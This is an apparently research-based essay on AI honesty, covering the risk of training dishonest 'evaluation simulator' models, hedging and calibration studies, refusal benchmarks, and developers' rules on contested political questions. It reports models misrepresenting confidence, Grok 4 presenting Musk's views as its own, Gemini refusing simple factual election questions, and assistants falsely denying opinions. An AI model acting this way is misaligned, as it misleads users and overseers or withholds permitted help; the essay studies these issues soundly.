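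1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs as well as possible becomes an evaluation simulator.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The first result is more worrying for disputed questions. If graders usually give higher marks to confident answers about the minimum wage, a model can earn those marks by learning what graders like, regardless of what it has concluded from the evidence. Resolved forecasts are safer training material because events rather than graders' tastes settle them. But the second result still applies, because a model with a perfect record on resolved forecasts could be reporting honestly or saying whatever evaluators will accept.

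The word "impossibility" in the title could mislead, because the second result says only that training may produce a dishonest model, not that it will or is likely to. The result applies to training that does not favour any one of the models that perform equally well. Real training may favour one of them, for example because honest reporting is simpler to learn, though nobody has shown that it is. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback could also come from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings and might distinguish honest models from dishonest ones.

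Other assumptions also limit the proof's scope. It applies to ideal systems that perform as well as possible in every situation, and it assumes that the model and its developers use the same concepts to describe the world. It covers questions about the values of definite variables, such as whether the code works, so it doesn't directly apply to questions about a poem's merit. It also counts an answer as honest if the model thinks that answer is the most likely one, so a model that says "yes" is equally honest whether it is 51 or 99 percent sure. The theorem therefore doesn't address calibration.

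Researchers can test for evaluation simulators when they know more than the graders. They can train a model on easy code with marks from an ordinary engineer, then give it harder code with bugs they planted. If its answers follow the engineer's likely mistakes, it has learned the wrong policy. Researchers can't run this test on the wage rise because they have no hidden answers to compare with the model's.

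## When does hedging inform, and when does it mislead?

Even when an assistant has formed an honest estimate, a careless hedge can leave the user no wiser. Suppose a café owner asks whether to support another rise in the minimum wage, and the assistant replies, "It's a complex question, and a rise may or may not be a good idea." Nothing in that reply is false, but the café owner can't tell what the assistant is unsure about, so he doesn't know whether to look for better studies, think about his priorities or check his own accounts.

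Here are five more useful replies, each with a different reason for doubt. The details are fictional.

| Reason for the hedge | Reply | What the café owner can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | "It's unlikely to cost jobs in your town. I'd put the chance at about 20 percent." | Decide whether a one-in-five risk is acceptable |
| Thin evidence | "I lean towards little effect on jobs, but I know of only two studies of towns as small as yours." | Treat the answer as provisional |
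| Disagreement among experts | "Economists who have read the same studies still disagree about rises this large." | Read the best case on each side |
| Dependence on a value | "It would probably raise pay for many people and keep a few out of work. Whether that's worth it depends on how much you care about each group." | Work out what matters most to him |
| Missing information about the user | "For your café, it depends on how many of your staff earn less than the new minimum. Do you know?" | Answer the question |

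A reply may need more than one of these hedges, but it should use only the ones that apply. If the assistant says that economists disagree when all it lacks is the café's payroll, the owner may read studies when he should be checking his payroll. If the dispute is about how many jobs would be lost, telling him that the answer depends on his values is worse, because he may conclude that evidence can't help him.

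### Warnings on every answer

A warning that appears on every answer can't help a reader tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 checkable questions and gets 80 right. If it adds "I may be mistaken" to all 100 answers, an answer with the warning still has an 80 percent chance of being right. If it instead adds the warning to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and only 8 of the 80 right ones, an answer with the warning is wrong 65 percent of the time (15 out of 23), and an answer without it is wrong about 6 percent of the time (5 out of 77). A newcomer may learn from a blanket warning that the assistant makes mistakes, but repeating it adds no further information.

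*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on the placement of hedges. People worked with an AI partner and judged its turns, some of which were objectively wrong. When the researchers hedged every incorrect turn and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect turns fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed.

The results were much worse when the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty. It flagged 29 wrong turns but also 13 correct ones, and people's acceptance of those correct turns fell from 87 to 49 percent. Acceptance of the wrong turns it flagged fell from 57 to 41 percent, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the wrong turns it missed rose from 56 to 62 percent. That small rise may be chance, but people may also have taken the missing hedge as reassurance.

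*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that hedged wording lowers people's trust in an answer, while confident wording raises it even when the answer is wrong. A company that wants users to trust its assistant therefore has a commercial reason to make it sound confident.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust in an assistant, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the choice to act on what it says. It points out that chat logs record what users type next but provide little evidence of their beliefs or later decisions. Controlled experiments have found that uncertain language can change how much people rely on an assistant, and that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support.

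These experiments mostly depend on researchers knowing which answers are right, so they can see whether people reject the wrong ones. Nobody can score the café owner's decision that way. A researcher could instead ask him what the assistant thinks, how certain it is, and why it isn't more certain, then compare his answers with what the assistant was supposed to convey.

### Hedging to hide a view or avoid blame

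Someone who says that a wage rise "may" eliminate jobs can claim to have warned everyone if jobs disappear, and can point to the word "may" if they don't. An assistant can hedge in the same way to protect itself or the company behind it.

Hedges can also hide an opinion. If an assistant has an estimate but tells the user only that economists disagree, the user will probably think it has no view. Reticence, which means declining to give one's own verdict while still informing the user, doesn't require hiding that one has a view. The assistant can say, "I'd rather not take a side, but here is what the studies found."

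Uneven hedging is harder to notice. Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure (*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, 2024). In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change. In the other, scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination made autism more likely. ChatGPT wrote that the climate scientists "conclude", but the vaccine study "suggests" a "possible link".

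ChatGPT was right to believe the climate claim and disbelieve the vaccine claim. But its job was to report what each group of scientists thought, and it strengthened one group's "probable" and weakened the other's. It could have kept "probable" in both headlines and added that the evidence contradicts the vaccine claim. The same habit would do more harm in a summary of minimum wage research, where the model's belief is much less secure and few readers would notice the slant.

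### What readers take "likely" to mean

Belem and colleagues also compared how people and models interpret words for uncertainty. The ten models they tested are now old, but the results for people are still useful. The researchers showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought this was, in steps of five percentage points. Participants could not know about the boss's pets, so their own beliefs were unlikely to affect their answers.

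As a group, people put the 14 phrases in a sensible order, from least to most certain. But two people chosen at random gave the same number for the same phrase only about 18 percent of the time. Seven of the ten models agreed with the group more often than a typical person did.

The models did worse on statements they could identify as true or false. The researchers used trivia for this test and again asked only how sure the speaker was. For the same phrases, the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true. People's answers changed far less. An assistant with this bias could misreport how confident an expert is just because it disagrees with her.

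Adding a number, as in "likely, about 70 percent", removes much of the ambiguity about probability. The assistant still has to say in words whether the remaining doubt comes from thin evidence or from a dispute among experts.

### When the wording doesn't match the model's confidence

Even if everyone agreed that "likely" means 70 percent, the word would inform users only if an assistant used it when it was about 70 percent confident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models often don't do this. They tend to sound decisive and hedge little, and in a 2023 study their stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were. The paper also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. Users in these situations may have the greatest need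 for a clear account of the odds.

A model could still be informative if it used hedges in its own consistent way. If it always said "perhaps" when it was 90 percent sure, regular users could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 out of 20 did, its confidence was 75 percent. They then averaged the confidence figures for each hedge.

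The same hedge signaled different levels of confidence on different kinds of questions. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge on one dataset differed from the model's confidence in individual sentences with that hedge by 11 points on similar questions and by 26 points on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with differences of 8 and 12 points.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings (where 1 means identical rankings) fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences. A user could therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it says "perhaps" or "probably".

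This way of measuring confidence detects whether a model repeats itself, which is not quite the same as whether it is sure. The difference matters for uncheckable questions. If training has taught a model to say "economists disagree" every time, it will appear fully confident in that sentence, and the measurement will give no information about the model's own estimate.

### Rewriting answers to match confidence

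Several teams have tried to close the gap. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a 2025 method that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes, trains a model to choose hedges that fit its confidence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and edit its answers afterwards:

1. Estimate how confident the model is, for example by generating 20 answers and measuring how many agree in meaning.
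2. Correct that estimate using questions with known answers. If the model is right less often than its confidence suggests, lower the number.
3. Find hedges that readers associate with the corrected number, using a prepared list.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges.

The team tested this on five open models and three sets of questions with answer keys. When they measured confidence by agreement among the 20 answers, the gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right shrank by 45 to 59 percent on average. The method worked better than telling a model to hedge. The "readers" were three small language models, although the team compared their judgements with human ratings.

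Yeh and colleagues recognise that a hedge has a range of interpretations, and represent it with a curve called a Beta distribution. The curve has two parameters, a and b. The average interpretation is a ÷ (a + b), and readers agree more closely when a + b is larger. Once a grader has marked the answer, the researchers add 1 to a if it was right or to b if it was wrong. Their penalty, called Faithfulness Divergence, is

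(a + b) × (distance between the new curve and the old one)

where the distance is a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Readers who confidently take a wrong answer to be right therefore produce a large penalty. But the formula has an awkward consequence, which shows up if we apply it to two hedges that both suggest 80 percent on average:

| How readers interpret the hedge | a and b | Penalty if the answer is right | Penalty if it is wrong |
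|---|---|---|---|
| In much the same way | 8 and 2 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
| In very different ways | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The ambiguous hedge gets the lower penalty whether the answer is right or wrong, so a model trained only to reduce this penalty could learn to be vague. Yeh and colleagues' method limits this risk because it corrects the average interpretation and tries to preserve the original level of agreement.

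Step 2 needs known answers, so the minimum wage question poses the same problem here as in training. Yeh and colleagues found that corrections from one dataset helped on the others, but all of their datasets had answer keys. The method also adjusts only a hedge's strength. It could change "The rise cost no jobs" to "The rise probably cost no jobs", but the café owner wouldn't learn that the doubt comes from a dispute among economists.

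### Is refusing to answer honest?

Some researchers measure honesty by counting refusals. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 12,158 questions about pictures, all labelled unanswerable. Some questions call for a correction, such as one that mentions a blizzard when the picture shows no snow. But the largest group, with 3,983 questions, is "subjective or philosophical", such as whether a scene with elephants evokes a sense that all living beings are connected.

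The models refused 21.3 percent of the questions on average, and most refused fewer than 5 percent of the subjective ones. Zhu and colleagues call the low rate on subjective questions a "systemic shortcoming", but it comes partly from how they chose the questions. They kept only those that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, which removed many questions that models tend to refuse.

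The larger problem is the assumption that an honest model would refuse, which also appears in text-only tests of "unanswerable" questions. An assistant could instead predict that many viewers will feel a sense of connection when they see elephants gathered at the water. The scoring also counts "This is a complex question" as an implicit refusal, so the useless reply to the café owner might be scored as honest.

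Training a model to refuse more often can worsen the reasons it gives for refusing. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples of honest replies, its refusal rate rose from 29 to 99 percent, but the average score for its reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10.

### How often should an assistant hedge?

Counting hedges causes similar problems. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a statistical method to stop automated auditors from reporting patterns that aren't there. In one test, they used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to look for topics on which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, stated disputed claims as fact. The instructions suggested questions such as whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the Bronze Age collapse.

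The instructions also set the standard for good calibration at hedging in at least 67 percent of answers to contested questions. In an average run, the auditor found about 12 patterns of questions on which GPT-4o mini seemed to fall short of this standard, and nearly all of them held up when tested on new questions. The statistical test needed some threshold, and the method would work with a different one. But Madras and colleagues give no reason for choosing 67 percent, and a developer might be tempted to adopt it as a target.

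A 67 percent target is hard to justify in general. When informed people disagree, an assistant should say so nearly every time, so 67 percent is too low. If "contested" also covers questions that are controversial only among the public, some will have well-supported answers that need no hedge. The target would be right if those questions made up exactly a third of the sample, but someone would have to examine the sample to find out. One could also measure how often careful experts hedge on the same questions, though this would copy any bad habits in their profession.

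An assistant could hedge at the right overall rate and still hedge on the well-supported answers while stating the disputed ones flatly. The audit also checks only whether a reply contains a word from a list of hedges. Like earlier tests that matched stock phrases, it can miss doubt expressed in other words, and it counts a long, dogmatic answer as hedged if it says "possibly" about a side issue.

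### Changing the evidence to test the hedge

A better test changes the evidence and checks whether the hedging changes with it. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch national elections. It turned the parties' own explanations from two official voting guides, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Netherlands' StemWijzer, into 485 short passages of similar length. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash) then answered questions such as where a party stands on military support for Ukraine.

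Anyone can look up a party's position, but the researchers controlled what evidence each model saw. They therefore knew how much confidence that evidence justified. These are the average scores for Germany:

| Evidence | How the researchers made it | Average adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Gave the model the party's position and reasons | 97% |
| Noisy | Hid that passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
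| Counterfactual | Substituted the opposite position, taken from an ideologically distant party | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Absent | Removed the passage | 86% |
| Vague | Rewrote it to conceal the party's position | 85% |
| Contradictory | Added an opposing passage, taken from an ideologically close party | 80% |

The vague passages are written to sound like evasive politicians. One describes peace in Europe as a top priority that demands determined action, but leaves out whether the party would send weapons.

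The scores combine faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality and calibration. To pass on calibration, a reply must commit to an answer without hedging when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is vague or contradictory, the reply must hedge, explain what is wrong with the evidence and not commit to an answer. A reply that uses outside knowledge fails in every condition. Three other language models judged each reply by answering yes-or-no questions, and the majority decided.

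The models' average scores were about the same with vague evidence as with no evidence. But near-perfect marks for impartiality raise the vague-evidence average, while the no-evidence average covers only calibration. The models pointed out the problem with a vague passage only 61 percent of the time, and in about a quarter of cases they added claims that weren't in it.

When given contradictory passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often chose whichever came first and ignored the other. Claude mentioned both but didn't fully describe either. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch BBB, the models tended to merge the passages into a compromise that neither supported. Peters and colleagues suggest that models have too little knowledge of new parties to detect the conflict, but they inferred this from the pattern of answers and didn't measure it directly.

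When there was no evidence, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude scored 83 percent and Qwen 74 percent, because they usually said the evidence was missing but sometimes answered from memory anyway. When they did, Claude matched the party's real position 93 percent of the time and Qwen 79 percent. Peters and colleagues treat these answers as failures, partly because parties change their positions after a model's training ends. That is a good reason to include a warning about the date, but "The documents don't say; as of early 2025, the party supported this" seems honest and more useful than declining to answer.

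The counterfactual condition raises a similar doubt. A model passes if it confidently reports the false position in the passage, and fails if it adds that this contradicts its other information about the party. A voter would surely want to know about the contradiction. The high scores here show that the models were faithful to the document, but not that they said what they believed.

The models also toned down strong political language, in effect hedging other people's claims. GPT-5.4 did this most in German, and all three models treated the parties unevenly, with the largest differences for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. The judges disagreed more on this point than on other aspects of impartiality. The judges also compared the replies with the standardised passages, in which intensifying words were more than twice as frequent as in the parties' originals.

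In the Dutch test, the models ranked in the same order and did worst on the same kinds of evidence, though their scores were higher. The tendency to choose the first passage did not reappear. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts against human ones, and each model gave only one reply per question, so small differences between the models mean little.

The same approach could work for the minimum wage, even though nobody knows the true effect. A tester could give an assistant a dozen strong studies that agree, then two weak studies, then a dozen strong studies that conflict. The assistant should sound more confident with the first set than with the other two, and tell the café owner whether its doubt comes from too few studies or from studies that disagree.

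## How should an assistant answer on contested public issues?

An assistant that has an honest estimate of what a minimum wage rise does, and can explain its doubts clearly, still has to decide whether to tell the café owner which side it favours. A popular assistant makes that decision for millions of voters at once, so developers have written rules about it. The rules draw on four policies:

- Reticence: keep back its own verdict while still informing the user.
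- Range of views: describe the positions that reasonable people hold.
- Verdict on lopsided evidence: say plainly what the evidence supports when most of it points one way.
- View on request: say what it thinks, with reasons, if the user asks.

An assistant can combine these approaches, and most developers want it to. "Should my state keep the death penalty?" is a good test case because the answer depends on both facts and values.

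### The facts and values in the death penalty dispute

Supporters of the death penalty often argue that it deters murder. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed more than three decades of studies and concluded that they don't show whether the penalty lowers homicide rates, raises them or makes no difference. One flaw was that the studies ignored the effect of alternatives such as life imprisonment. In a survey published in 2009, however, 88 percent of leading criminologists did not believe that the penalty deters murder. An assistant can therefore say with confidence that there is no good evidence of deterrence, but it would go further than the committee did if it said that the penalty doesn't deter anyone.

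Opponents of the death penalty often point to wrongful convictions. Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Nobody can count innocent prisoners directly, so the team extrapolated from the exoneration rate among prisoners who remained under threat of execution, whose cases receive the most scrutiny. People can dispute the estimate, but not the fact that courts have sentenced innocent people to death.

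A voter needs a value judgement as well as these facts to decide whether to support the death penalty. Suppose she cares only about how many innocent people die, and 4 percent of those executed are innocent. She should support the penalty if each execution prevents more than 0.04 murders on average. Another voter thinks it is ten times worse for the state to kill an innocent person than to fail to prevent a murder, so his threshold is 0.4. A well-known 2003 study estimated that each execution prevents 18 murders, which is well above both thresholds, but the National Research Council found that no such estimate could be relied on. People who think that murderers deserve to die, or that the state may never kill a prisoner, can decide without an estimate.

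### What can be said for and against each policy

Here is how an assistant might answer the question under each policy:

| Policy | Reply |
|---|---|
| Reticence | "I'd rather not take a side on this. I can go through the research on deterrence and wrongful convictions with you." |
| Range of views | "Some people think the worst murderers deserve to die. Others think the state should never kill a prisoner. Others accept the penalty in principle but don't trust the courts to apply it." |
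| Verdict on lopsided evidence | "The research doesn't show that it prevents murders, and courts have sentenced innocent people to death. Whether it's ever deserved is a moral question that the research can't answer." |
| View on request | "I'd abolish it, mainly because nobody can undo a wrongful execution. If you think justice requires death for some murders, you may reasonably accept that risk." |

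The main argument for reticence is that an assistant nobody elected could have too much power over public debate. If it told every user to oppose the death penalty, one company's training choices would influence the debate in every state. Its moral leanings may also be an accident of its training data, in which case users lose little by not hearing them. But a reticent assistant can still influence people through which studies it mentions and in what order, and users who don't know its leaning can't correct for it. Reticence about values can also easily lead to reticence about facts. An assistant that avoids the subject because it is political may fail to tell a user that courts have sentenced innocent people to death.

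Describing the range of views helps people who want to make up their own minds. Someone who has heard the death penalty discussed only in terms of deterrence may never have considered that it could be just in principle and still too dangerous for real courts to use. But the assistant has to decide which views to include. It will presumably leave out the view that the state should execute shoplifters, which is already a judgement about what is reasonable. If it gives every remaining view equal space, users may also assume that each has equal support.

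An assistant should give a verdict when the evidence is lopsided. For example, a user who has read that each execution saves 18 lives should hear that an expert committee found such estimates unreliable. Deciding when the evidence is lopsided enough is hard, because agreement among experts is an imperfect measure. Some of the criminologists surveyed about deterrence may have doubted it partly because they opposed the death penalty on moral grounds.

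An assistant that gives its view on request is the most candid of the four, and lets the user examine its reasons. But people may defer to it, and it can be unclear whose view they are getting. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about contested issues. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked up what Musk or the company might have said in order to match it. A user who asked for Grok's opinion could therefore get Musk's, presented as Grok's. xAI changed the instructions to require independent analysis.

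The best policy differs between parts of the question. On whether the death penalty deters murder, the assistant should give a verdict, because a user who hears only that "some people think it does" will learn less than he could from the research. On whether murderers deserve to die, a range of views is more useful, and the user loses much less if the assistant withholds its own. If he asks for that view anyway, a short, clearly labelled answer seems defensible, provided the assistant has a stable view.

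### Developers' written rules

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. The January 2026 text rules out even white lies, a stricter standard of honesty than many people set for themselves. On political subjects, it compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline politely while acknowledging that it has one.

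Anthropic limits this reticence to disagreements that come from different values or from ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. This approach combines three of the four policies and doesn't forbid the fourth.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as requiring a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value could support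 either withholding or sharing an opinion on the death penalty. A voter may choose more independently without the model's opinion, but she may understand its summary better if she knows which side it favours.

The 2025 version had more specific rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on it, lists rules to assume an objective point of view, to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and not to lie. On moral questions, OpenAI wanted the model to give relevant context, such as laws and cultural attitudes, generally without taking a stance. It made an exception for clear violations of fundamental human rights, which the model should call wrong. This exception is hard to apply to issues such as the death penalty. Many opponents think that executing anyone violates the right to life, and whether they are right is a large part of the debate.

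Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also notes that users can still explicitly override "user-level" rules. In 2025 the rules on objectivity, perspectives and lying were all at that level, so a student could ask for a one-sided speech for the death penalty without making the model break its rules.

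Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is mainly about human control. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's own models from 2027. It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Applied to political answers, the ban on hidden reasoning would seem to let an assistant openly decline to take a side, but it would not let one decide that the death penalty is wrong and then select facts to support that conclusion without telling the user.

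Under Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, Gemini should respond with a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without sharing her own. But from 2024, Google had Gemini decline many questions about elections and political figures, including some with simple factual answers.

xAI publishes the standing instructions that it gives Grok. In July 2025 these briefly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The requirement of substantiation sounds like a verdict policy, but the instruction encouraged claims because of their political flavour, which has nothing to do with how strong the evidence is.

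Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audits whether models follow their developers' own documents, mainly by having a model from the same developer judge the replies, and reports compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

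### Is it honest to keep a view back?

Suppose an assistant leans towards abolishing the death penalty, and a user asks what it thinks. It could keep its view back in three ways:

- "I do lean one way, but I'd rather not take a side on this."
- "I'm an AI, so I don't have opinions."
- A list of arguments on each side, with no mention of its own view.

An assistant that admits to a leaning but declines to state it is being honest, because the user knows what it has withheld. Denying that it has an opinion is dishonest if it has one. A list of arguments is acceptable if the user asked for arguments, but as a reply to "What do you think?" it can hide an opinion just as a vague hedge can.

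Anthropic's rule clearly permits the admission and doesn't permit a false denial. OpenAI's 2025 Spec was a little more demanding, because it treated deliberate omissions as lies if the missing information would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant that withheld its assessment of the deterrence studies could break that rule. Its moral leaning is different, since the user would learn nothing about the death penalty from hearing it. He would learn something about the assistant, though, and might then read its summary of the arguments more critically. An assistant with a strong leaning therefore has some reason to disclose it, even without arguing for it. A model that says "I don't have opinions" must be telling the truth about itself under the 2026 Spec's brief definition of honesty.

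Repeated neutral questions can partly test whether an assistant has a view, a method Ren and colleagues used for beliefs about facts. If the assistant favours abolition in 19 of 20 wordings, its claim to have no opinion looks false. If the answer changes with the wording, "I don't have a settled view" is accurate. The test isn't conclusive, because a model that must choose between two options may consistently pick one without holding anything as firm as a belief. A developer who rewards a model for never expressing political opinions may also teach it to deny having them, which is worse than teaching it to decline to share them.

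### The US rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two principles for the language models the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

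Truth-seeking fits the deterrence question well, because it would require a model to report that the research is incomplete and contradictory. Ideological neutrality is harder to apply. The exception for judgements a user asks for seems to allow a view on request. But the order's only example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which its critics mostly associate with the left, so a vendor could reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias.

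In December 2025 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract for non-compliance, the vendor may have to pay to remove the system.

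This approach relies on contracts, documents and complaints rather than a minimum test score. The principles apply only to federal purchases, so they affect what an ordinary user hears about the death penalty only if a company sells the government the same model it offers the public, or trains its government and public models the same way.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a broader obligation in their 2024 article *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They are concerned about "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident replies that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such reply may do little harm, but they argue that many would gradually degrade science, education and the shared knowledge of a democratic society.

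They found that European law contained only limited duties to tell the truth, most of which applied only to particular sectors. They therefore proposed a new duty for companies that provide language models, based partly on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. The European Commission has since abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, one of the laws they considered building on.

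Careless speech is easiest to identify when there is a ground truth to compare it with. A court could establish that an assistant invented a study to show that executions prevent murders, but it couldn't establish in the same way whether murderers deserve to die. The most useful part of Wachter and colleagues' proposal for contested questions is therefore procedural. They want companies to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes, so that neither a company nor a government decides alone.

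A legal duty of truth could sensibly require an assistant to cite real sources, show its uncertainty and avoid presenting one side's position as settled. Critics can still object that the officials who enforce it might punish answers they dislike. This objection is weaker against a rule about invented references than against a rule about which moral views are balanced. Democratic procedures don't entirely remove this risk, because a majority can be wrong about the evidence or unfair to a minority's values.

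### How developers measure even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test built on paired prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an explanation of why the Democratic approach to health care is better and one of why the Republican approach is better. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, including essays, analysis and humour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three questions:

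- Did the model help both sides equally well?
- Did it acknowledge opposing arguments?
- Did it refuse?

These were the main results for even-handedness, meaning equally good help for both sides:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences between the top four models are too small to mean much, particularly since one of the tested models did the grading. Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, and got broadly similar results. It acknowledged that the test focuses on US politics and single replies, and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

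The results for acknowledging opposing arguments were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent. A model can therefore treat the two sides equally and still give most individual users a one-sided reply. If one person asks for the case for the death penalty and another asks for the case against it, they can get equally good essays that include no serious objections. That may be what they asked for, but it is a different kind of balance from describing the range of views to each of them.

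OpenAI published its own evaluation a month earlier. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral wording, to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model looked for five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What the model does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint |
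| User escalation | Amplifies the user's political slant |
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as its own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side where several views are legitimate |
| Political refusal | Declines to engage without a good reason |

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but were less objective on charged ones, especially strongly charged liberal ones. A test with only neutral wording would have missed most of this bias.

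The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If 1 percent of messages are political, as the public collections of chats suggest, up to 1 percent of political replies could be biased. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be up to 250,000 biased replies.

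Under OpenAI's evaluation, a model shows bias whenever it presents a political opinion as its own, even if the user asked for the opinion and the model gave its reasons. The view-on-request policy therefore fails by definition. Someone who values candour over neutrality would score the same reply as a success. Neither company's evaluation can settle that dispute, because the scoring rules in each already depend on an answer to it. The newest models in both evaluations date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how today's assistants compare.

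### Balance where the evidence is unequal

Tests of symmetry compare two replies with each other, so they can miss errors that affect both. A model could get full marks by exaggerating the evidence for deterrence in one essay and the evidence against it in another, or by writing two equally poor essays.

Tests that compare an assistant's responses to opposing requests can penalise accuracy. If one user asks for proof that vaccines cause autism and another asks for proof that they don't, a good assistant will help the second user far more. Giving them equally persuasive essays would be false balance, which means presenting unequal positions as if they had equal support. A tester can leave such pairs out, but then has to decide which questions are legitimately contested, and the test's result depends on that decision.

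Journalists have misrepresented scientific opinion on climate change by giving competing views equal attention. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff studied coverage in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53 percent of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although by then most climate scientists had concluded that human activity was contributing substantially. Each article may have quoted its sources accurately, but a regular reader would have come away with a poor idea of what scientists thought.

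In experiments that Derek Koehler published in 2016, people saw how many experts on a panel of economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some also read a comment from an expert on each side. These readers found it harder to tell issues on which the economists largely agreed from issues on which they were divided, even though they could see the panel's votes. An assistant that quotes one economist for a policy and one against it may therefore mislead the café owner, even if it also reports that nearly all economists are on one side.

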